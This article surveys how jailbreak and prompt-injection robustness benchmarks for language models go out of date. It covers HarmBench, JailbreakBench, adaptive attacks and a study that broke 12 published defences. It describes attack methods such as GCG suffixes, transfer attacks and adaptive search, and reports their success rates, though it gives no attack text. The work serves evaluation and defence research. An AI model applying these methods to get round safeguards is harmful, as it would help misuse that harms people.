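# Keeping adversarial robustness benchmarks valid for closed and future language models

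## What a robustness benchmark measures and how its scores go out of date

Companies that build large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or making a weapon. Users have found many ways around those refusals. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help it would normally refuse, and an adversarial robustness benchmark is a standard test of how often jailbreaks work. Developers use the scores to find weaknesses and decide whether to release a model. The scores also inform purchasing and regulation.

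A second kind of attack, prompt injection, hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking. Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a jailbreak can be the goal of a prompt injection. Researchers have worked out most of the measurement problems by studying jailbreaks.

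How quickly a score goes out of date depends partly on how outsiders can access the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and keep and rerun the model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its provider's interface. The provider may sell a series of dated versions, or snapshots, under one name and may retire any of them, so a test run in March can be impossible to repeat in June.

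### The parts of a test

A benchmark needs a set of harmful requests, a set of attacks, a system to test and a judge. An attack takes a plain harmful request and rewrites it or wraps it in other text. The system responds, and the judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) decides whether the response counts as harmful.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. To choose the requests, the team ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models. They dropped any prompt that fewer than two models answered unsafely, because it might not be dangerous. They ranked the rest by how many models stayed safe, because an attack can only break a safeguard that already works. Two reviewers then picked 24 requests in each of 11 categories of harm, 264 in all. The team ran 12 attacks from existing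 work on eight open-weight models. A group of language models served as the judge and rated each response on two scales, one for whether it treated the harm as acceptable and one for whether it gave usable help. The team later left one attack out of the results because the judge could not handle it.

The team also sent every request without any attack. Across all systems, 11.08% of responses to the plain requests were unsafe, against 18.65% under attack. The difference, 7.57 percentage points, is what MLCommons calls the Resilience Gap:

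$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe-response rate on plain requests} - \text{safe-response rate under attack}$$

Without the plain run, a tester would blame the attacks for failures that happen without them. Three of the eight models had negative gaps, meaning they behaved more safely under attack than when given the same request plainly. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether those models had spotted the attack, had failed to understand it, or had given obscured responses that the judge misread. *JailMeter* (2026), a re-evaluation of known jailbreaks, did find that small models sometimes looked safer than large ones because they could not follow a complicated attack and gave irrelevant answers.

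The 264 requests are a sample of what attackers might want, and the judge is a stand-in for a considered decision about what is harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how poorly such a sample can represent harmful requests. They inspected 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier large comparison and found some that broke no provider's rules under any reasonable reading, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests on political activities, they judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A model that answers allowed requests gets a worse score without being any less safe.

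### Attack success rate

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attacked requests that get a response judged harmful:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attacked requests that get a response judged harmful}}{\text{attacked requests tested}}$$

The formula leaves open how many tries each request gets. Maple and colleagues divide harmful responses by all responses under attack. Many other studies allow up to $K$ tries and count the request as broken if any one of them works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out what this does to the number. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

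$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

so an attack that works 1% of the time on a single try works about 60% of the time over 90 tries. The attack is no better than before.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one attack many more tries than another. The first scored 89% with 392 sampled responses per request, and the second scored 31% with one. They also sent the plain requests, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model with a reputation for caution, and sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes output highly random. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. Several published jailbreaks had scored below 60% on the same model, although with a different judge. A study that allows many tries should therefore show that its attack does better than repeating the plain request.

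The choice of judge can matter even more. For the same class of attack, Nguyen and colleagues got 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another.

### The attacker a score assumes

A score also assumes a particular attacker. Security researchers call the description of what that attacker wants, knows and can alter, and what resources they have, a threat model. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, argue that a threat model for a language model should state, among other things, the model's standing instructions, which parts of the input the attacker may change and by how much, and what output counts as success. Their reason was that most new defences in earlier work on neural networks had failed later tests, often against attack methods that already existed when the defence came out. They also tested a newly published defence for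 language models, whose mathematical guarantee assumed that the harmful request would appear word for word in the input, and got past it by letting the attacker reword the request.

For closed models, the most important part of a threat model is how much access the attacker has. A white-box attacker has the weights and can calculate how each change to the input changes the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read responses. Some attacks fall between the two. For example, the "gray-box" attack in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words but not the weights.

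Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the target. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack changes to suit the model or defence, often by using its responses. A black-box attacker with enough queries can run an adaptive attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared several families of attack on recent Anthropic models. An adaptive search succeeded in 8.52% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.02% on Fable 5. A single-shot persuasion attack with no feedback succeeded in 3.00% and 0.42%, and fixed templates did worst. (These rates count attempts, so they are not comparable with rates that count requests.) On the newer Fable 5.1, the two rates were much closer, at 8.75% for the search and 7.63% for the single-shot attack. A static test would have greatly understated the weakness of Fable 5, but only slightly understated that of Fable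 5.1.

In a transfer attack, an attacker uses white-box methods to build an attack on an accessible model, called the surrogate, and then tries it on a closed model. Schwinn and colleagues cite early work in which surrogates with 7 billion parameters, small even then, were enough to produce attacks that transferred to GPT-4, though how reliably attacks transfer is still disputed. Benchmark builders have to keep surrogates separate from the models they test, because an attack tuned on a model puts that model at a disadvantage. MLCommons had such a rule but discovered after testing that one attack had used one of the models being tested.

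### What a closed product consists of

A tester who sends requests to a closed product is usually testing a model with safeguards, meaning everything that blocks harmful output, including refusal training and filters around the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection after the event. OpenAI also applies stricter behaviour to accounts it considers higher risk. Two testers with different account histories could therefore get different scores from the same product, and a tester who sends thousands of harmful requests seems likely to receive the stricter treatment.

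Some products also pass requests between models. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that classifiers check every request to a Fable model. If they flag a biology request, the less capable Opus 5 may answer it, and for offensive cybersecurity the substitute is Opus 4.8. Anthropic's apps switch automatically, but developers who use the programming interface must set up switching themselves, or flagged requests get no answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded switches in a separate log and not in the answer, so independent evaluators who didn't check the log would credit Fable 5 with the work of Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reported that at launch Fable 5 also downgraded certain requests about advanced AI development without any visible sign, until researchers complained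 and Anthropic changed the policy.

Even a model's standing instructions affect how it handles harmful requests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 handled such requests better on the claude.ai website, where safety instructions precede every conversation, than through the API without those instructions. Anthropic saw the same effect in Mythos 5.1 two months later.

A benchmark can legitimately test either the whole product or the model alone. The whole product matters to someone worried about real misuse, while testing the model alone may give more information about what happens if a filter fails. A score is hard to use for either purpose unless readers know which was tested.

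### Five ways to lose validity

A measurement is valid to the extent that it measures what it is meant to. Robustness scores lose validity in several ways, which need different remedies.

**Providers patch published attacks.** OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods to make sure its safeguards still cover them, so an attack it already knows about is a poor guide to how its models will handle a new one. *JailMeter* reran 11 known jailbreaks on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that success generally fell on newer models. The study took this as a sign of better safety training, which may be right, but success would also fall if developers had only learned to block those 11 attacks. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), an attack retested on a newer model, after updates and disclosure to developers, had lost much of its effectiveness but not all of it.

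**Test material reaches the training data.** This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident because developers collect training text from the internet, where researchers publish benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filter models and reported a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts compared with prompts from public benchmarks. Either contamination or harder new prompts would explain the drop, and the comparison alone cannot distinguish the two. OpenAI had the same concern about a public benchmark of hacking ability. After its Astra model scored 100%, the company built an internal version from 20 software flaws disclosed more recently. A developer could also tune a model to score well with a known judge, so Maple and colleagues keep the details of theirs private.

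A benchmark saturates when scores are so close to the limit that it no longer separates models. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document that accompanies a release, Anthropic reported harmless responses to 99.64% of plainly harmful requests, against 99.69% for the previous model. The company kept the test because it can still show whether a model has got worse. It also generated 70,000 harder requests whose harmful intent was less explicit, and the two models scored 99.18% and 99.28%. With so many requests, that difference was statistically significant, but Anthropic's reviewers saw no meaningful difference in safety. A judge can also cause saturation at the other end of the scale. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that one benchmark's own judge rated 97.4% of responses unsafe, while other judges put the rate for the same prompts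 between 12% and 45%.

**Attackers improve.** A score can go out of date even if the system, the requests and the judge all stay the same. Rerunning the old attacks on the old weights will reproduce the old score, but that score will be misleading because people now have better attacks.

**The system or the judge can change while the model or benchmark keeps its name.** Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that the company had retrained a filter, cutting the number of biology requests diverted from Fable 5 by about 85%, but the model's name stayed the same. Anthropic's own platforms got the new filter first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow, so for a while "Fable 5" had different safeguards depending on where a customer bought it. When Anthropic ran WebArena, a test of web-browsing agents, for the Opus 4.6 card, it replaced the GPT-4 model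 in part of the official grader with one of its own models and rewrote the grading instructions. It disclosed this in a note under the table, which a reader who copies out the score can easily miss.

Several of these changes can happen at once. The average Resilience Gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the drop as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all differ between the versions.

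### An invented example of a patched attack

In this invented example, a tester has 100 harmful requests and access to a closed chat product. The tester runs a published attack, the provider updates the product without changing its name, and the tester runs the attack again. The tester then runs a reworded attack of the same class. Each request gets one try per run, and the same judge scores every run.

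| Run | Harmful responses out of 100 | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, before and after the update | 2 | n/a |
| Published attack, before the update | 60 | 58 points |
| Published attack, after the update | 5 | 3 points |
| Reworded attack, after the update | 55 | 53 points |

The score of 60 measures how the product performed on one date against one fairly weak attacker. Someone with this text and one try per request could get harmful help on most of these requests. A more skilled or patient attacker might have done better, so the score is a lower bound on the product's vulnerability.

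The score of 5 means that people who copy the published text will now mostly fail, which is useful because copying takes no skill. But the product may not have become twelve times more robust, because the provider could have reached the same score either by retraining the model thoroughly or by adding a filter that recognises little beyond the published wording.

The 55% attack success rate makes the second explanation much more likely, because the same class of attack still works on most requests. The drop from 60% is not real evidence of a small improvement. With 100 requests per run, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points if the runs are treated as independent, so a 5-point drop could easily be chance.

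The reworded attack's score before the update is missing. If it would have been 90, the update gave substantial protection beyond the published text. If it would have been 55, the update stopped only that text. The tester could check this on the old version of an open-weight model, but nobody outside the company can check it on a closed product whose old snapshot is gone. The meaning of the 55 also depends on how the tester found the new wording. If it was the first one tried, the score is fair evidence about the whole class of attack. If it was the best of 200 wordings tried on the same 100 requests, the score shows what a determined attacker can do, but is partly due to luck.

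If the tester now publishes the reworded attack, the provider can patch that as well, and the next rerun may give 5 again.

### Five views on what to do

Researchers disagree about how to get out of this cycle. Some would keep attacks public, run them on open models and stick to simple goals that anyone can check, in the spirit of JailbreakBench, which publishes its attack files. Others hold that a result is meaningful only if the attacker adapts to each model. A third proposal addresses patching and contamination by regenerating the test set regularly, so that exposure of the old one stops mattering. A fourth is to have an independent body keep the test private, and a fifth is to report how much time, money or skill a successful break takes. These approaches can be combined. For example, an independent body could hold a private test, renew it every few months and publish how much time, money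 or skill its adaptive attackers needed.

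## The case for published attacks, open models and simple goals

Scientists usually trust a result because someone else can repeat the work and get the same answer. Many jailbreak scores can't be checked this way. The attacker may have kept the attack text secret, the provider may have changed the product, or the judge may have been a closed model that now behaves differently. In its strictest form, the case for open testing is that such a score isn't evidence about robustness at all, because nobody can find out why the result happened that one time or whether it would happen again.

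The complaint applies to official tests too. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues describe a Stanford project from late 2024 that runs many models through the same safety tests. They note that the UK AI Safety Institute had published results for five language models without naming them. Outside groups had also tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but other researchers could not corroborate the results.

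The benchmarks HarmBench and JailbreakBench published attacks in 2024. The argument for open models and simple goals came a year later, partly as a criticism of what those benchmarks measure.

### HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) began *HarmBench* by surveying earlier papers on automated jailbreaks. They found at least nine ways of testing attacks, and the papers rarely compared the same attacks. Unreported details could also change the results. For example, when the judge only checked for set phrases, the maximum response length could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%.

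The team standardised as much of the procedure as possible. The benchmark has 510 harmful requests, 110 of which come with an image. The team wrote them after summarising the usage policies of four AI companies, and removed requests that people would often make for innocent reasons. A hundred requests refer to a supplied background text, which makes them more specific and harder to satisfy with a search engine. One team member tried 20 of these on Google and could not satisfy any of them, while Google searches satisfied about half of the requests tried from two older datasets.

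HarmBench reports the usual attack success rate. It fixes each response at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model always picks its most probable next token, so the same weights should give the same response each time.

For the main judge, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model. The judge agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, against 88.4% for an earlier judge based on GPT-4. Mazeika and colleagues wanted an open judge because a closed one can change without warning and may not exist a year later. Their rules count a response as harmful if the model clearly tries to do what was asked, even if the code it writes has errors, for example, because otherwise an incompetent model would look safe.

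They also tried to stop researchers from fitting their attacks to the test. Researchers may tune an attack on 100 of the requests but not on the other 410. While building it, they use a second, slightly less accurate judge, so that the attack isn't tuned to the errors of the judge that will score it.

The team ran 18 attacks on 33 models. Every attack did badly against at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Within a family of models, larger ones were no more robust than smaller ones.

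Nine of the 33 models were closed, and their results are harder to interpret. Attacks that need a model's weights could not run on them directly. The interfaces for Claude and Gemini included filters that testers could not remove, so a low score might reflect a robust model or an effective filter. The team left out OpenAI's models from March 2023 because OpenAI had not guaranteed they would be available after June 2024.

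### JailbreakBench

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) focused more on the attacks themselves. Many researchers had withheld the text of their jailbreaks, and public websites that collected them had gone offline, so the team built an archive. For each attack, the archive records the exact input, the model's response, the judge's verdict, the settings and the number of queries the attacker used. A public leaderboard lists the results with their dates and threat models.

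The benchmark has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. About half are new, and the rest come from earlier datasets, including HarmBench. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The team flags any defence that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests.

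The benchmark accepts white-box, black-box and transfer attacks. It places few restrictions on attackers, except that they may not change the system prompt or write the start of the model's response. Chao and colleagues standardised the defences but let people write their own attacks, since a good attacker would adapt to each defence. They note that testing a defence with an attack built on an undefended model gives only a lower bound on how often the defence can fail.

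To choose a judge, JailbreakBench compared six candidates with the majority verdict of three experts on 200 attack responses, and added 100 harmless examples. Llama 3 70B agreed with the reference labels 90.7% of the time and GPT-4 90.3%. JailbreakBench chose Llama because anyone can keep a copy of it. HarmBench's judge agreed only 78.3% of the time, largely because it marked harmless examples as harmful, although it had scored 93.2% on HarmBench's own examples. Using an archived judge makes two runs comparable, but the judge repeats its mistakes in both. JailbreakBench also limits responses to 150 tokens by default, while HarmBench allows 512, which is another reason not to compare their scores directly.

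### What happened to the archived attacks

One of the attacks in the archive is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It uses a model's weights to search for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. Because GCG needs weights, Chao and colleagues built the strings on Vicuna, an open-weight model, and tried them on two closed OpenAI models. The strings worked for 80% of requests on Vicuna, 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4.

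After the team released the strings, success on the GPT models fell to about 5% in a test on 5 June 2024. The team thinks safety patches were the likely cause. Success on GPT-4 was already 4% before the release, so almost all of the drop must have come from GPT-3.5. OpenAI could have seen the strings before the public did, because the team shared them with leading AI companies first.

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI made GPT-3.5 more robust in general or only blocked strings like these. The benchmark lists the model as GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, a dated snapshot. If the team retested that same snapshot, its safeguards had changed under the same name.

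HarmBench's results contain another sign of patching. Between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate of a set of well-known handwritten jailbreaks fell from 24.5% to 2.8%. The success rate of plain requests rose from 21.3% to 33.0%, so asking the newer version directly for harmful help worked more often than using a famous jailbreak. The success rate of an adaptive attack, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, fell only from 47.7% to 39.2%. The newer version seems to have learned to recognise the famous jailbreaks without becoming much more robust.

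An attack can fail for reasons other than a patch. One popular handwritten jailbreak worked for 90% of requests on Vicuna but for none on either GPT model, and Chao and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had blocked it. But it also failed every time on Llama 2, an open-weight model that ran without a filter in that test.

The Vicuna result is still useful because anyone can download the same weights, strings and judge, and should get close to 80%. Chao and colleagues found differences of one to three percentage points between running some models locally and through a cloud service, far smaller than the fall from 47% to 5%. The GPT-3.5 result shows that attacks built on Vicuna could break a commercial product in 2024, but a researcher with a new defence or explanation can no longer test it on that model.

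### The argument for simpler goals

Publishing everything does not help much if people disagree about what counts as success. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, contrast language models with the image classifiers on which researchers first studied adversarial attacks. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$, they define the worst an attacker can do as

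$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d(f(x), f(\tilde{x}))$$

$C(x)$ is the set of altered images the attacker may use, and $d$ measures how far the output moves. A successful attack gives a lower bound on $\delta^*$, and a mathematical proof can give an upper bound. For images, researchers agreed to count only very small changes to the picture, and $d$ measured only whether the label changed.

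With a language model, the attacker can write anything, so $C(x)$ has no natural limit. The distance $d$ becomes a judgement about how harmful a response is. People disagree about that, and companies train their models to different standards. For example, Schwinn and colleagues object to counting copyright violations in a general robustness score, as HarmBench does. Some models reproduce existing text even when nobody attacks them, because their developers never trained them to refuse, so an attack has no safeguard to break.

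They propose that researchers work on smaller problems as well as the full one. A dataset could cover a single kind of harm, such as instructions to use slurs, which software can detect far more reliably than harmfulness in general. Researchers could also drop harm from the test entirely. In their main example, a developer trains a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a certain hidden input, and the attacker tries to get the key. Researchers can then check whether the attack worked by looking for the key in the response, without needing a judge.

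The hidden key also solves a problem with ordinary jailbreak tests, where a failed attack may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. Schwinn and colleagues think today's automated attacks are weak, noting that human attackers still did better and that automated attacks often failed even on undefended models. With the hidden key, the tester knows in advance that a working input exists, so if the attack doesn't find it, the search has fallen short. The weakness of this test is that a model trained to guard one key may resist attack quite differently from a model trained to refuse thousands of kinds of harmful request.

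They want academics to spend less effort on breaking the newest commercial product and more on open-weight models, including small ones, which nobody has yet made robust. They ask providers to keep fixed versions of closed models available to researchers for guaranteed periods. They also want public leaderboards, and they ask reviewers to discourage the use of attacks that have no public code.

### Why closed systems make progress hard to measure

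*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a 2025 workshop paper by Rando, Zhang and two colleagues, makes a similar argument: attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than earlier problems in the field. One of the four, Florian Tramèr, had also worked on JailbreakBench.

A successful attack is hard to define because harm has no formal definition and there are no agreed limits on what an attacker may do. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage will produce harmful text without revealing an interesting weakness. Defences are hard to build and test because researchers cannot search efficiently through all possible text for the worst input.

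Evaluation is difficult partly because of the judges. A defence might contain a filter that resembles the judge, so that whatever gets past the filter is also missed by the judge. A developer could even put the judge itself inside the defence and get a perfect score regardless of what attackers could actually do. Closed products are also updated silently, and Rando and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot confirm whether a behaviour persists from one version to the next, or reliably test possible solutions.

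Their position is less strict than the view that unrepeatable results are not evidence. They see two good reasons for this research, finding real security problems and advancing scientific understanding, and want each paper to state which one it serves. An attack on a closed product can show that the product is dangerous even if nobody can define harm precisely. For scientific questions, they think formal, well-defined problems are more productive.

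The 47% result on GPT-3.5, for example, gave OpenAI a sound reason to act in 2024, but researchers can learn little from it about which defences work, because nobody outside the company knows what it changed afterwards.

Prompt injection fits this standard more easily than jailbreaking does. The attacker often wants a specific action, such as sending an email, and a tester can check whether the agent sent it. Rando and colleagues still think the range of possible attacks is too large for a simple standard problem.

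Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published a revised version with a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. By then two of the four, including Rando, worked at Anthropic. The four accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say the worst case has barely improved, because most models still produce harmful responses under some attack.

Supporters' own history of the field includes evidence against simple goals. Robustness to tiny changes in an image was about as well defined as a problem can be, but after a decade it is still largely unsolved. The clear definition did let researchers show that dozens of published defences had failed, so simple goals may help researchers more in exposing false progress than in making real progress.

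### What open-weight models can establish

Researchers can change one thing about an open-weight model and measure the effect. Mazeika and colleagues tested a training method that repeatedly attacks the model with GCG and teaches it to refuse. They compared the new model with Zephyr 7B, which came from the same base model without that training. GCG succeeded 69.5% of the time on Zephyr and 5.5% on the new model. The success rate of an adaptive attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language fell only from 66.5% to 60.8%.

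That is direct evidence that training against one published attack can almost eliminate it while leaving a different attack nearly as effective as before. With a closed product, outsiders can only suspect that this has happened.

Open weights also let researchers look past the response a model happens to give. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, sent JailbreakBench's 100 plain requests to four small open-weight models. When the models always chose the most probable next token, none gave a harmful response, so all four had a score of 0%. The team then estimated the total probability of harmful responses:

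$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y \,:\, J(x, y) = 1} p(y \mid x)$$

This adds up the probability $p$ of every response $y$ of length $L$ that the judge $J$ marks as harmful. Since nobody can list every possible response, the team followed only the most probable branches. The estimate was 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral 7B. The calculation requires next-token probabilities, which a provider may not reveal.

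### Patching, training and regression tests

The most serious objection to publishing attacks is that patching and contamination then destroy their value as a test. Chao and colleagues hoped developers would train on their archive, and offered it as a first dataset for teaching models to resist jailbreaks. HarmBench forbids tuning on its test requests, but outsiders cannot check whether the developer of a closed model has complied.

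Supporters can reply that old attacks are still useful as regression tests, which software engineers use to check that old faults have not come back. OpenAI already reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods for this purpose. Such a test is informative mainly when the model fails, because the developer has then missed an attack that anyone could have tried. If a new model resists a 2024 attack, the developer may have dealt with that attack and no others. Regression testing is a good reason to keep the archives, but supporters who rely on this argument give up the claim that a low score on them shows general robustness.

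The case is stronger for open-weight models. Their developers can train on the archive before release, but they cannot quietly patch copies that people have already downloaded. Researchers can also run new attacks on the old weights and learn whether the original score overstated the models' robustness.

### Missing filters and older models

Open-weight models usually lack the filters that surround a commercial product, a problem Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge. Real attackers have to get past all of a product's safeguards, and research on a bare model may miss weaknesses that appear only when these safeguards interact. It may also underestimate the safeguards, since filters that read a model's inputs and outputs have done well in tests. Simplified tests can overlook easy attacks too. People found simple rewordings that broke most leading models after automated attacks had failed to reveal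 the weakness.

One reply is to build the filters in the open. JailbreakBench includes five defences that anyone can put around a model, one of which blocks text that looks unlike ordinary language. On Vicuna, this filter cut the success rate of GCG from 80% to 3% but left the popular handwritten jailbreak at 90%. Researchers can repeat that experiment and work out why the filter catches one attack and misses the other. They still won't know how a commercial filter behaves. Chao and colleagues also warn that they did not adapt the attacks to the defences.

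Open-weight research may also lag behind the most capable models. Schwinn and colleagues answer that open models are improving quickly and that robustness remains unsolved even for small ones. Open models are therefore suitable for studying how attacks and defences work. Someone deciding whether a particular closed product is safe to release will still have to test that product.

### How people use the two benchmarks in 2026

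Developers were slow to report results on shared tests. When Kaiyom and colleagues surveyed 24 prominent models in 2024, they found complete HarmBench results for only three, all from OpenAI. For three others, they found results for an earlier version. To fill the gap, they ran 321 HarmBench prompts and four other test sets on all 24 models.

Two years later, researchers still use HarmBench and JailbreakBench, often by reusing parts of them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents HarmBench as a standard framework that is especially useful for repeated rounds of safety training. A June 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench*, a download page for the judges, showed about 13,500 downloads of the main judge, though the count doesn't show who used it or for what.

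Kapoor and colleagues combined JailbreakBench's requests with the less accurate of HarmBench's two judges, the one supplied for developing attacks. They tried 18 known jailbreak templates and sampled 100 responses for each pair of request and template. On three of the four models, the judge marked at least one response to every request as harmful. With up to 1,800 responses per request, some of those successes could be false positives even if the judge rarely produces them. The test has also saturated, with those three models tied at 100%.

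## The case for attackers that adapt to each model

Developers can block a published attack without fixing the weakness behind it, so supporters of adaptive testing argue that a benchmark should specify an attacker instead of a list of attacks. The benchmark would state what the attacker knows about the target, which methods it may use and how many tries it has for each request. The harmful requests and the judge would be the same for every model, but the attacker would write new text for each one and revise it after seeing the responses.

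The strictest version of this view is that passing a fixed test is almost no evidence of robustness, because real attackers choose their methods after seeing the defence. The main evidence comes from research on image classifiers, where defences repeatedly passed fixed tests and then failed against attacks designed for them.

### How defences for image classifiers failed

An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. A white-box attacker can calculate a gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would change the output, and use it to adjust the image step by step until the classifier gives a wrong label. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

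Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted that year. In seven of them, some part of the defence made the gradient useless, so the standard search failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. They broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partly, within the limits each original paper had set for the attacker.

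One of the seven turned the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. Those digits jump between values, so the step has no useful gradient. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, and reported 80% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the step to calculate the gradient, and robust accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so the extra defence made the model less robust.

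The other two defences relied on adversarial training, and the team could not reduce the robustness claimed for either. Redesigning the attack does not break every defence, so surviving a serious attempt is some evidence of robustness.

Athalye and colleagues also recommended counting the best attack on each image, not the best attack overall. Put in terms of attack success, let $s(a, x)$ be 1 if attack $a$ works on input $x$ and 0 if it fails. For $n$ inputs, they prefer the second of these scores:

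$$\max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x s(a, x) \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \max_a s(a, x)$$

If two attacks each break a different half of the images, each scores 50% on its own. Counting an image as broken when either attack succeeds gives a score of 100%, which is closer to the actual risk because a real attacker can try both.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, but the tests were often poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Many developers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The new attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers. No single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This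 is a problem for benchmarks, which have to run much the same procedure on many models.

### Attempts to standardise a strong attack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried to automate as much of the evaluation as possible. Their AutoAttack runs four different attacks in a row, with no settings for the tester to choose. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers. For all but one or two, depending on the version of AutoAttack, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, and for 13 it dropped by more than 10%. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

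AutoAttack became the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). The leaderboard excludes classifiers that have no gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop on each input, because the standard attack can fail on them for reasons unrelated to robustness. It flags results that look unreliable and accepts adaptive attacks submitted by outsiders. For each model, it lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. Commercial chat products would not qualify, since they usually sample responses at random and outsiders cannot calculate their gradients.

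Even with these precautions, the standard attack could miss many of a defence's weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested a defence that had done well against AutoAttack. An attack designed for the defence cut its robust accuracy from the 72% its developers claimed to 11% on one set of images, and from 48% to 14% on a harder set.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reported a different problem with AutoAttack, whose default changes to images are large enough for simple detectors to catch nearly all of them. Other attacks did better against models with a simple detector. An attack that is strong against a model without filters can therefore be a poor choice against a commercial product that has them.

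### Twelve defences for language models

By 2025, researchers were testing most defences for language models against old prompts or generic automated attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

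Their attacks all repeat the same cycle of proposing inputs, scoring the results, keeping the promising ones and updating the search. They used four kinds of search:

- Gradient search uses the model's weights. The team found it unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model on the scores its attempts receive. The attacker model also got the part of each paper that explained the defence.
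- In evolutionary search, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another rates them.
- Human red-teaming was a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The 12 defences fall into four groups. Three defences add or repeat instructions in the model's prompt. Search succeeded more than 95% of the time against two of these, compared with as little as 1% for static attacks, and reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against the third. Another three defences train the model on known attacks. The attack success rate against one of these rose from a reported 2% to 96%, and the other two failed in every case or nearly every case.

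Four of the defences are separate filters. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The last two defences rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Attacks redirected the model to a different task about as well with one of these defences as with none. Against the other, MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

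The team also compared static and adaptive prompt injection on 80 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a test for models that use tools. The table gives the attack success rates for two of the models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
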